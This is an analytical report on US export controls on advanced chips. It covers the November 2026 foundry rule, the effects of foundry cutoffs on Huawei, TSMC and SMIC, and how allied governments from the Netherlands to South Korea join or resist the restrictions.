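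The confusion had a real basis, however, because the foundry rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule for its worldwide licence requirement. Without that requirement, a foundry might have to presume that a chip was controlled and still need no licence to send it to an independent designer in, say, Malaysia. Moolenaar complained of this ambiguity in his letter and asked the government to enforce the foundry checks.

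### The change of November 2026

Members of Congress were also worried about Chinese-owned designers based outside China. In June 2026, a Democratic and a Republican senator urged the administration to stop foundries from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to the Taipei Times article *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). BIS had already said that sales to such subsidiaries required a licence. But a foundry could avoid the requirement if a packaging check showed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, because the check did not depend on who owned the designer. The senators' request and Moolenaar's letter suggest that the foundry provisions of the November rule had support well before the Megaspeed scandal.

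The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), stops foundries from relying on packaging checks for many chip designers. BIS says it wants to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in other countries. The clearest account of the change is *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, by 이 (2026) in the South Korean newspaper ETNews. If a designer is based in a listed country or has an ultimate parent headquartered in one, a foundry can no longer rely on its own check or a packaging firm's, but only on the designer's approved or authorised status.

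The listed countries include China, Russia and others that BIS groups together over national security concerns, missile proliferation or arms embargoes. BIS added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in South-East Asia that order AI chips in pieces small enough to stay under the transistor limit.

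Companies also have ordinary reasons to set up there. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) describes a growing number of Chinese technology and chip companies with a corporate base in Singapore and factories in Malaysia. They want to reduce their association with China, which may help with customers as well as regulators. A foundry cannot tell from the address alone whether a customer is a front for a restricted company or a business that wants to sell abroad, and BIS now treats both the same way.

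### One order before and after

Suppose a designer in Singapore with a parent in Shenzhen orders a 7 nm chip from TSMC. The die measures 220 square millimetres, which gives it an official count of about 20 billion transistors, and the package contains no HBM. Neither the designer nor its parent is on the Entity List, and nothing suggests that the chip is for anyone else.

Before 19 November 2026, TSMC had to presume that the chip was controlled because 7 nm is below the 16/14 nm threshold. The designer could not vouch for the chip because having a Chinese parent prevented it from being approved or authorised. But TSMC could ship the chip without a licence if TSMC or an approved packaging firm such as Amkor packaged it in Taiwan and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

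Since 19 November, neither check counts, because the designer is in Singapore and its parent is in China. Either fact alone would rule out both checks. TSMC must treat the chip as a controlled data-centre chip and obtain a licence.

The chip's real performance does not change this. Even if it did as much work per square millimetre as the A100, its score would be:

220 × 6.04 ≈ 1,330

The chip needs a licence only because its designer has no accepted way to prove its actual performance, which is below the 1,600 points at which the density test begins.

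Small changes to the order give different results:

| Order at TSMC | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| The chip described above | No licence after a packaging check | Licence |
| Two of the same dies in one package (40 billion transistors) | Licence | Licence |
| The same chip, with a Singaporean parent instead | No licence after a packaging check | Approved status or a licence to ship to Singapore |
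| The same chip, from a Taiwanese designer with no foreign parent | No licence after a packaging check | No change |
| A planar 28 nm chip from the original designer | No presumption | No change |

The Singaporean-owned company also loses the packaging checks, even though it has no Chinese connection. Unlike a Chinese-owned company, it can apply for approved status. It cannot use authorised status while it waits, because Singapore is not among the countries whose designers qualify.

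### The orders that TSMC and Samsung halted

The Financial Times reported on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. TSMC told Reuters the next day that it would comply with the new rules as applicable and would not comment on market rumours, according to The Straits Times. Two unnamed people who had seen TSMC's guidance provided the details of its halt on affected orders at 16 nm and below.

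Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed whether they complied. The pause on non-Chinese designers fits a rule that also covers independent designers in Singapore or Brazil, though TSMC may have paused more shipments than the rule required while its lawyers studied the text.

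Foundries had 120 days to finish Huawei's chips in 2020, but this time BIS filed the rule only three days before it took effect. Morrison Foerster mentions only a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on their way, so TSMC and Samsung probably have unfinished wafers for Chinese customers that they cannot sell to anyone else.

The rule affects phone and car chips because it removes the easiest way to show that a chip is not for AI. In 2025, for example, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi introduced a phone processor called the XRING O1. TSMC makes it at 3 nm, and it has about 19 billion transistors and no HBM. Before November, a packaging check could have cleared such a chip, but a foundry must now presume that it is meant for a data centre.

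Chips for driver assistance face the same problem, and some resemble AI processors more closely than phone chips do. They run neural networks on camera images, and the most powerful may have too many transistors to have passed the old check anyway. The new rule makes the biggest difference to chips with well under 30 billion transistors, which BIS had considered very unlikely to be advanced AI chips.

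### Industry's objections and the wait for licences

South Korean companies worry about lost business. According to 이, smaller designers that lacked approved status were the main users of the packaging checks. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are South Korean, including Samsung, Doosan Tesna and Nepes. For less than two years, these firms could clear a Chinese or Singaporean designer's chip by vouching for it. That part of their business may now go elsewhere or disappear.

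Another objection is that the rule catches too many harmless chips. BIS could have kept the packaging checks and lowered the transistor limit, for instance to 20 billion at 7 nm, which would have excluded the chips most likely to exceed the density threshold. But buyers could still have linked many small chips, and the lower limit would have caught more phone processors as newer nodes increased their transistor counts. An exemption for phone chips would have required someone to verify how the chips were used, which the foundries had already struggled to do.

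The case for BIS's approach is strongest for designers with hidden owners. The Sophgo case made it plausible that one customer's false statement could lead to millions of diverted dies, while a mistaken refusal would delay a legitimate designer or lose it a sale. The argument is weaker for established phone and car companies, whose products are sold publicly and easy to take apart. Licensing lets BIS distinguish between the two groups, but only if it can process applications quickly.

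According to Faisal, both foundries told customers that they would stop deliveries while they sought licences. BIS may well approve consumer phone chips, as Park's industry source expects. But phone makers plan launches around fixed dates, so a licence that arrives three months late may be little better than a refusal. Chip companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, which remains in force in the meantime.

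## What losing a foundry has done to the firms and countries involved

Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, the first full year after TSMC stopped making its chips, while TSMC's revenue rose by 25%.

### Huawei before and after TSMC

Huawei publishes its revenue, and market researchers estimate how many phones it ships:

| Year | Total revenue (billion yuan) | Revenue from phones and other consumer products (billion yuan) | Phones shipped |
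|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 859 | 467 | 240 million (IDC) |
| 2020 | 891 | 483 | 189 million (IDC) |
| 2021 | 637 | 243 | 35 million (Omdia) |
| 2022 | 642 | 214 | – |
| 2023 | 704 | 251 | – |
| 2024 | 862 | 339 | 46 million, mainland China only (Canalys) |

The fall in shipments partly reflects Huawei's sale of its cheaper Honor brand in November 2020. Honor had been shipping about 70 million phones a year. Even without those phones in the 2020 figure, Huawei's shipments fell by about 70% in 2021.

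Losing Google's apps in 2019 also hurt Huawei's sales abroad, but its sales collapsed in China too, where phones do not come with those apps. Honor's new owners could buy processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek, and the brand shipped more than 50 million phones in China in 2022. The contrast suggests that a lack of chips was Huawei's main problem in China.

Huawei's net profit reached a record in 2021, partly because the company sold Honor, so it is a poor measure of the damage. Revenue from telecoms operators fell by only 7% that year. Base stations need far fewer processors than phones do, so Huawei could make its stored chips last longer in that business.

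Huawei ran out of its own phone processors about two years after the cutoff. Counterpoint Research estimated that HiSilicon, Huawei's chip arm, had a zero share of the world market for phone processors in the third quarter of 2022. By then Huawei was selling phones with processors from Qualcomm, which had a US licence to supply it with 4G chips only.

In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro with a new processor it had designed. TechInsights took the phone apart and concluded that SMIC had made the chip with a 7 nm process. That was an older generation of technology than the 5 nm process TSMC had used for its last Huawei processor in 2020. Chinese customers still bought the phone, and Huawei's consumer revenue grew by 35% in 2024.

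Huawei said it expected revenue of more than 880 billion yuan for 2025, close to its 2020 peak. It has become China's leading designer of AI processors and SMIC's most important advanced customer. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's column on TMTPost, puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43%, and the share of Cambricon, another AI chip designer, at 11%. Huawei survived the cutoff but lost about three years of growth and most of its phone business outside China.

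### How quickly TSMC filled the gap

Huawei's apparent share of TSMC's revenue slipped only from 14% in 2019 to 12% in 2020, although deliveries stopped in the middle of September. TSMC also reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. China's share fell from 22% in the third quarter of 2020 to 6% in the fourth:

Third quarter: 22% × $12.1 billion ≈ $2.7 billion

Fourth quarter: 6% × $12.7 billion ≈ $0.8 billion

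TSMC replaced Huawei's business within one quarter. Its quarterly sales to Chinese customers fell by about $1.9 billion, but its sales elsewhere rose by about $2.5 billion. Huawei had inflated third-quarter sales by rushing to collect its last chips, so TSMC's growth came on top of an unusually high base.

TSMC lost Huawei as a customer at a lucky time. Apple was launching its first 5 nm phones and computers, and the pandemic had raised demand for electronics so much that chips were short worldwide. TSMC's advanced factories were full, so it could hardly have earned much more by keeping Huawei.

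### SMIC under its own restrictions

BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) reports that the presumption of denial covered items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. Most chipmaking machines can be used for several generations of chips, so SMIC could still seek licences for equipment that worked at 7 nm as well as for older generations. In October 2022, BIS restricted machines for advanced Chinese factories much more broadly.

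SMIC has nevertheless grown quickly. Its annual revenue rose from $3.9 billion in 2020 to about $9.3 billion in 2025. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue first passed $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 36.1% from a year earlier, with 93.7% of capacity in use. James argues that US sanctions have given SMIC a captive market, because Chinese designers that cannot use TSMC have to accept SMIC's prices. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion. Chinese customers provided 90.8% of it, compared with about 60% in 2019.

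Much of this growth comes from older technology. SMIC's co-chief executive cited power-control chips, specialty memory and controllers in explaining the third-quarter result. These are used alongside an AI processor in a server but do not need a 7 nm process. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) concludes that Chinese foundries can fill their factories and make money with mature processes, but have not closed the gap in lithography, precision measurement or the most advanced nodes.

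National output figures have the same weakness when used to measure advanced production. China made 484.28 billion chips in 2025, up from 108.72 billion in 2015 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*), but that total counts a cheap power chip and an AI processor as one chip each.

SMIC's delay behind TSMC at each node is more informative. SMIC began mass production at 14 nm in late 2019, about four years after TSMC's 16 nm. TechInsights found a SMIC 7 nm chip in a bitcoin-mining machine on sale since 2021, three years after TSMC's 7 nm. In late 2025, TechInsights classed a SMIC processor from a Huawei phone as 5 nm, though it was less dense than TSMC's 5 nm chips from 2020. By then the delay had grown to at least five years.

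The lengthening delay fits the view that equipment controls work, but three nodes are not much evidence. Newer nodes are harder for every foundry, and the Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, before SMIC's listing. The controls also left Chinese chipmakers time to stock up on older DUV machines, which raised China's share of ASML's equipment sales from 14% in 2022 to 41% in 2024. These purchases let them add capacity at nodes they had already mastered, which is easier than moving to a new one.

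### How many AI chips China can make

SMIC stopped publishing its revenue by process node in 2022, so estimates of its advanced output rely on supply-chain sources, teardowns and officials' statements. Most of the detailed ones date from 2025:

| Source and date | What it estimates | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, February 2025 | Yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C | Close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier |
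| CSIS, March 2025 | SMIC's 7 nm capacity at the end of 2025 | 50,000 wafers a month |
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, June 2025 | Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips in 2025 | At most 200,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm, September 2025 | Ascend processors produced in 2025 | About 805,000 |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | Huawei's plans for 2026 | 600,000 Ascend 910C processors; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascend models |

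Kessler's figure is a quarter of SemiAnalysis's for the same year. SemiAnalysis included processors that Huawei assembled from TSMC dies it had stockpiled through Sophgo, whereas Kessler seems to have meant new production in China. Kessler was also defending the controls before Congress, which gave him a reason to prefer a low number. Some estimates count dies and others count finished processors, and each Ascend 910C contains two dies.

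A yield is also hard to interpret without knowing the chip's size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects, the yield is e^(−area × defects per unit of area). SMIC's version of the Ascend die measures about 6.65 square centimetres, so a 40% yield implies 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, a phone processor of 1.07 square centimetres would yield about 86%.

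These numbers allow a rough check of whether the estimates fit together. About 80 Ascend dies or 600 phone processors fit on a wafer. If Huawei also needs processors for 50 million phones a year, it would use:

AI processors: 1.6 million ÷ (80 × 0.40) = 50,000 wafers a year

Phone processors: 50 million ÷ (600 × 0.86) ≈ 97,000 wafers a year

But 43% of 50,000 wafers a month is 258,000 a year, much more than this total of 147,000. Chips for servers, base stations and cars could account for some of the difference. SMIC's real capacity may also be smaller than CSIS expected, or its yields lower than the Financial Times reported. Huawei may also be unable to get enough high-bandwidth memory, a shortage that SemiAnalysis expected to limit its output in 2026.

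Other Chinese designers seem to be short of wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's 7nm capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. If the shares TMTPost reports are right, the 13 companies other than Huawei and Cambricon have at most 46% between them, or an average of 3.5% each.

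### What happened to listed companies and their suppliers

Economists have studied the Entity List much more than foundry cutoffs, because hundreds of companies are on it. Their results mostly concern companies that lost American parts, software or machines, and only some of those also lost a foundry.

Crosignani and colleagues compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on one of its lists with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. In the three years after a listing, the affected suppliers' revenue was 8.6% lower and their workforce 6.6% smaller than the comparison suggests they would otherwise have been. Their investment in plant and equipment did not change significantly.

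The suppliers' shares lost 2.5%, adjusted for the wider market, in the 20 days after an announcement. That is an average of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion across all 156. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a poster from Peking University, finds a similar loss of 2.93% for American suppliers, while Chinese suppliers to the restricted companies gained 3.48%. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli find in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that mutual funds hit by these losses sold shares in exporters to China, so some of the fall may reflect fund managers leaving the whole group.

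The suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list and formed 60–68% fewer new relationships in China, probably because they feared further listings or resale to a listed company. TSMC's quick recovery in 2020 was therefore unusual.

The New York Fed study could exaggerate the damage for two reasons. First, when BIS listed a customer more than once, the main analysis kept only suppliers whose shares had fallen most after the first listing, which removed 17 of the 156 cases. The results without this filter were similar but less precise. Second, the $130 billion figure is investors' first guess at future losses, which they may have revised later.

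Listed Chinese companies appear to have suffered much more. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared 149 of them with similar unlisted companies in the same industries. Over five years, listing reduced revenue by an average of 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on profit or the ability to cover debts. The effect on revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, although the fifth-year figure covers only companies listed before 2020.

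These averages should be read with caution. BIS had listed 1,227 Chinese organisations, but the study could use only those with enough financial data, including data for at least three years after listing. That requirement would exclude a company that quickly went bankrupt, which partly explains the finding that listed companies stay solvent. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether companies moved business to new, unlisted affiliates, which would look like a collapse in the listed company's sales. Huawei recovered much better than the average listed company, but it had more than a thousand times the revenue and far more state support.

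Crosignani and colleagues find that listed companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and kept about the same number overall. The companies' revenue could still have fallen sharply, since the new suppliers may have sold worse or more expensive parts.

### Patents and research spending

Studies disagree about whether the effect on innovation is positive or negative. *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, matched companies listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing cut patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for how often other patents cite them. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors. Among companies that were already patenting and had no such partners, listing had no significant effect.

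Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, find the opposite for an earlier restriction. In 2006, BIS proposed controls on 77 categories of goods with military uses, then dropped 18 from the final rule in 2007. The study compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% in value, while its research spending rose by 49.1% and its patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before.

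The dropped goods are a better comparison than unrelated products, but an imperfect one, because BIS considered military value, how much the United States exported and whether other countries sold the same goods when choosing which to drop. The rule also dates from when Chinese companies could still order advanced chips from TSMC, so its effects may differ from those of losing a foundry.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched companies on the Entity List with similar companies not on it for 2015–2022 and found no increase in research spending. The journal version, *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), uses the same method and period. But *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* finds a significant rise in patents and research spending among companies on China's mainland stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. According to the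 Peking University poster, only 46 of 670 organisations on the Entity List trade on those exchanges. These 46 are probably larger than most and better able to raise money for research.

Patents are also an imperfect measure, because a Chinese company may file more of them to win subsidies or fewer to avoid attention in Washington. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American applications at China's patent office fell by 12–40% in restricted fields compared with unrestricted ones. If American companies reveal less in China, Chinese engineers may have less to learn from, and their own patent counts would not show this loss directly.

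### Do cutoffs slow China's chip industry or speed it up?

Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary until January 2025, said in 2024 that the controls were working and that Chinese technology was years behind. René Haas, who runs the British chip designer Arm, warned a year later that the controls force "other ecosystems to grow up", according to Liu and colleagues. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* agrees with Haas, citing the New York Fed's figures as evidence that the policy deprives American companies of the money they need to stay ahead.

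Raimondo and Haas could both be right. A cutoff gives Chinese designers a strong reason to buy domestic chips and help SMIC improve them, which they lacked when TSMC was cheaper and better. But it also takes away the foreign chips and machines that would have made progress easier. Higher research spending shows that companies are trying harder, but some of that money goes to reinventing things they used to buy.

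China's growth since 2020 does not settle the matter either. Beijing set up its first large national chip fund in 2014, years before Huawei lost TSMC, so SMIC would probably have expanded without any cutoff, though nobody can know how fast. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the gap between American and Chinese AI models narrowed from nine to two percent in thirteen months. This is weak evidence about Chinese chip factories, because Chinese developers trained many of those models on Nvidia chips.

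Some observations would separate the two views better:

| Observation | If cutoffs mainly slow China | If cutoffs mainly speed it up | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between TSMC and SMIC reaching a node | It grows | It shrinks | Three years at 7 nm, at least five at 5 nm |
| Designers' choices when they may use either foundry | They return to TSMC | They stay with SMIC | Some still used TSMC's 7 nm process until November 2026 |
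| Chinese machines in advanced factories | They fill minor roles | They replace imported lithography | Reuters reported an EUV prototype in December 2025 that had not yet made working chips |
| Computing power of Chinese-made AI chips compared with Nvidia's | It falls behind | It catches up | Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei's total would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027 |

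Most of this evidence suggests that cutoffs have so far slowed China at the leading edge. McGuire's comparison is a forecast by a former White House official who supports the controls, but the lengthening delay between nodes does not depend on policy views. For mature chips and simpler equipment, the controls have probably sped up China's progress, because Chinese firms were able to develop substitutes and the controls gave customers a reason to buy them.

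Reuters' sources gave 2030 as a realistic date for working chips from China's prototype EUV machine. If such a machine becomes reliable enough for mass production, a cutoff that deprives China of advanced chips for several years could also have helped create a lasting competitor to ASML and TSMC. Whether that counts as a success depends on how much those years matter, and supporters who expect AI to advance very quickly value them most.

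### What the November 2026 halts have not yet shown

It is too early to measure the effect of the halts at TSMC and Samsung, which began less than three weeks ago. Neither company has said which customers or how many wafers the halts affect. The Straits Times reported that Reuters could not verify how the Chinese designers still using TSMC's 7 nm process had arranged to do so.

Customers headquartered in China provided about 9% of TSMC's revenue in 2025. This is a rough upper limit on TSMC's exposure because it includes older chips that those customers may still order. TSMC publishes its November sales in December, but the rule applied for only the last 12 days of November. The first full quarter under the rule will be the first quarter of 2027.

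The effect on Chinese designers depends on how many chips they had stored and how many licences BIS grants, neither of which is public. It also depends on SMIC's spare capacity, of which there was little before the halts. Any designer that moves a 7 nm product from TSMC to SMIC will have to compete with Huawei for wafers and adapt the design to a different process. Adapting the design can take a year or more, so replacements for the halted products may not appear until late 2027 or 2028.

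## How allied and host governments come to take part

In 1949, the United States and six Western European countries set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris to decide what their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. It later grew to 17 members, including Japan. CoCom had no treaty basis and no authority over companies. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, each government enforced the lists under its own law, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

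Allies took part because they also feared the Soviet Union and, at first, because they needed American aid. Under a 1951 US law, countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose that aid, though presidents regularly made exceptions. Some governments enforced the export controls carelessly. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine supplied the Soviet Union with banned milling machines, which US officials blamed for quieter Soviet submarines. After the sale became public in 1987, Japan tightened its controls, and Congress banned the company's products from the United States for three years.

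### The pipeline dispute of 1982

On 18 June 1982, the Reagan administration extended its ban on equipment for the Siberian gas pipeline to cover European companies, without its allies' agreement. Western European governments wanted the gas and, during a recession, the equipment orders. They also resented that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union.

European governments protested and told companies to deliver. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to ship compressors it had built for the pipeline. Britain used a 1980 law against foreign interference in trade to forbid four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown, to obey the American ban. Washington then denied American goods to companies that delivered. This penalty was serious because the European turbine makers relied on rotors from General Electric. Reagan nevertheless lifted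 the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. He cited an allied agreement on trade with the Soviet Union, but France denied having joined it.

The United States had leverage over the companies, but it was punishing them for obeying their own governments. The quarrel was probably hurting NATO more than the pipeline. A foundry's host government could create the same problem. If Taiwan ordered TSMC to supply a Chinese customer, Washington would have to back down or cut off the factories that make Nvidia's chips. The threat to withhold machines and spare parts is therefore less credible against TSMC than against a small packaging firm.

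A host government also has powers that BIS lacks. BIS has only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and they need local consent to inspect a warehouse. The host's police can search it, and its customs service has records of what left the country. The host's laws can also cover goods made without American technology, which the foreign direct product rule does not.

### The Dutch licence for EUV machines

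CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also keeps lists of sensitive goods, but members cannot veto each other's sales. Russia belongs to it and can block changes to the lists, so the United States has negotiated new chip controls mainly with the few countries that make chipmaking machines.

In 2018, the Netherlands gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, generally thought to be SMIC. According to a Reuters investigation, American officials looked into blocking the sale themselves but found that the machine's American content was below the 25% threshold. So Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government instead, and when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, an official gave him an intelligence report on what China could do with the technology. The licence expired that summer, and the Dutch government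 did not renew it.

EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so the Netherlands needed no new law to keep them out of China. Dutch ministers said they made the decision themselves. They changed course within about a year, which suggests that American lobbying mattered a great deal, though the intelligence may also have changed their view of the risk.

### The understanding of January 2023

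The US controls of October 2022 stopped American toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese factories, while Dutch and Japanese rivals could still sell many machines there. On 27 January 2023, the three governments reached an understanding in Washington but published no text.

Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment on 23 July. On 1 September, the Netherlands began to require them for its newer immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. Neither government named China in its rule. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the aims were to prevent military use, avoid unwanted strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. These reasons were probably sincere, since Dutch intelligence services had warned for years about Chinese espionage, but the United States determined the timing.

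The three sets of rules still differed. The American rules depended largely on what a Chinese factory made, and they also limited the help American engineers could give it. The Dutch rule listed specific machines, so ASML could still sell slightly older immersion models. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over some of these models when they were bound for advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country already controlled them. In September 2024, the Netherlands began requiring its own licence for the two models affected. ASML had already needed an American licence for those sales, so its business changed little, but the Dutch government now decided on the applications.

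BIS made a similar offer on a larger scale that December, when its new foreign direct product rule exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, but not Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. Bloomberg had reported in July that American officials were warning allies that they could use the foreign direct product rule broadly if ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron kept supplying China. BIS had used similar exemptions in 2022 to build its coalition against Russia. Companies in an exempt country may face much the same limits, but they apply to their own government for licences, and it can weigh their interests when it decides.

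Taking part also exposed the Netherlands and Japan to retaliation. China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, three days after the Dutch government published its 2023 rule. In 2024, according to Bloomberg, Toyota privately told Japanese officials that China might cut off minerals for car production if Japan tightened its controls again.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's government did not resist the 2020 US rule on Huawei. It did not order TSMC to keep supplying Huawei, and it did not need its own rule to stop TSMC because the company complied with the American one. MediaTek applied to Washington for permission to keep supplying Huawei. Taiwan depends on American weapons, so it had little reason to defy the United States to help a Chinese company.

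Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, along with about 600 other organisations from several countries. Taiwanese companies now need their government's approval to send these buyers controlled high-technology goods. The listing had little effect on TSMC, which was not knowingly supplying Huawei, but it mattered more for smaller suppliers. In 2023, Bloomberg had found several Taiwanese companies helping a network linked to Huawei build chip factories, for example by constructing cleanrooms and providing chemical supply systems. American law was hard to apply to much of this work, but Taiwan can investigate its own companies.

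The Sophgo case gave Taiwan another reason to act, because it had exposed TSMC to a possible American penalty. Taiwan had already acted on its own reasons for keeping technology from China. In 2022, it made stealing key technologies for a foreign power a specific crime, and in 2023 it put chip processes at 14 nm and below on the list of technologies this law protects.

Taiwan also limits the chipmaking technology its American ally can get. Officials said in late 2025 that TSMC's factories abroad must stay two generations behind its newest process in Taiwan. How strict this rule is depends on how officials count generations. The 3 nm process planned for Arizona in 2027 is one generation behind 2 nm, and two behind only if TSMC's next process, A16, counts as a full generation. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick proposed in September 2025 that half of the chips for the American market be made in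 the United States, Taiwan's vice premier said Taiwan would not agree. Many Taiwanese believe that other countries are more likely to defend the island while they need its factories, so moving the newest processes abroad could weaken Taiwan's security as well as its economy.

### South Korea

Samsung and SK hynix own large memory factories in China. By most estimates, Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes a similar share of its main memory (DRAM) chips in Wuxi. These factories are not foundries, but they need American machines and spare parts, which gives the US government leverage over both companies.

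The October 2022 controls would have required licences for much of this equipment, but BIS gave both companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it made the exemption open-ended by naming their Chinese factories "validated end-users", which can receive approved goods without individual licences. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. Shortly before the deadline, according to Reuters, the United States approved supplies for 2026 only, so Washington can now reconsider the permission every year.

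South Korea's government has spent more effort on preserving these permissions than on imposing its own restrictions on China. In 2023, the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK hynix from replacing Micron's sales in China if Beijing banned the American memory maker's products. China then barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. A South Korean trade official said the companies would decide for themselves whether to make up the lost supply. The government had reason to be careful with China, which had punished South Korean businesses after Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system.

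### What moved each government

Governments seldom admit that they acted under foreign pressure, so their motives have to be inferred from what they did and when:

| Decision | Probable main reason | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| France and Britain defy the pipeline sanctions, 1982 | Commercial loss | Sovereignty and gas supplies |
| The Netherlands stops licensing EUV machines for China, 2019 | American lobbying | Its own view of the military risk |
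| Taiwan accepts the Huawei cutoff, 2020 | Security dependence | US jurisdiction over TSMC |
| Japan and the Netherlands restrict more machines, 2023 | American pressure for matching controls | Their own threat assessments |
| The Netherlands licenses two older machines, 2024 | Exemption from US licensing | Its own threat assessment |
| Taiwan lists Huawei and SMIC, 2025 | Its own threat assessment | The Sophgo case and American pressure |
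| South Korea mostly leaves controls to Washington | Fear of commercial loss | The need for US permissions in China |

Dependence on American protection explains only part of the pattern. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops but has been more reluctant than Taiwan to take part in the restrictions. Its main military threat is North Korea, whereas Taiwan's is China, and South Korea's two largest chipmakers have far more to lose in China than TSMC does.

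The Dutch record shows the value of offering an exemption. The Netherlands accepted limits on ASML several times when it could write the rules and decide on licences itself. It objects much more strongly to a bill in the US Congress that would decide what those rules say.

### The MATCH Act

The bill's sponsors want American and allied controls to match. In their announcement, the Senate Democrats complain that US restrictions on chipmaking equipment are stronger than those of close allies, and that China uses front companies to evade limits on named companies. A primer by the Vandenberg Coalition (2026), which supports the bill, points out that China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion machines, which need constant servicing by ASML. American toolmakers would also benefit from matching controls, because they have been losing sales to competitors that face fewer limits.

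Members introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026, and four senators followed on 13 April with the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The Senate text asks allies to adopt "countrywide controls": a licence requirement for the most important machines wherever they are going in China, with a policy of refusal. It also asks them to refuse licences for a wider range of goods and servicing at certain factories. It sets this timetable:

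| Days after the bill becomes law | What the April Senate text requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Commerce and State departments begin talks with allies |
| 60 | They list the machines and factories to be covered |
| 90 | They brief Congress on the talks and on incentives for allies |
| 150 | They certify whether each ally has adopted matching controls |
| 240 | The latest date for certification if they use a single 90-day extension |

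Under the MATCH Act, if talks with an ally fail, Commerce would have to impose the controls itself. It could cover any foreign machine that has any American content or contains a chip presumed to come from American technology. ASML would struggle to redesign its machines to avoid such a rule. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the penalties could in theory include fines, seizure of assets and loss of American technology. It finds that the House version goes further in compelling allies to act, while the Senate version puts more emphasis on "positive incentives".

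The Senate text would exempt Samsung's and SK hynix's existing factories in China from the countrywide controls. The exemption applies to any factory that exists when the bill becomes law, as long as its owner and ultimate parent remain headquartered outside the countries of concern. It would not cover new factories or existing ones sold to a Chinese company.

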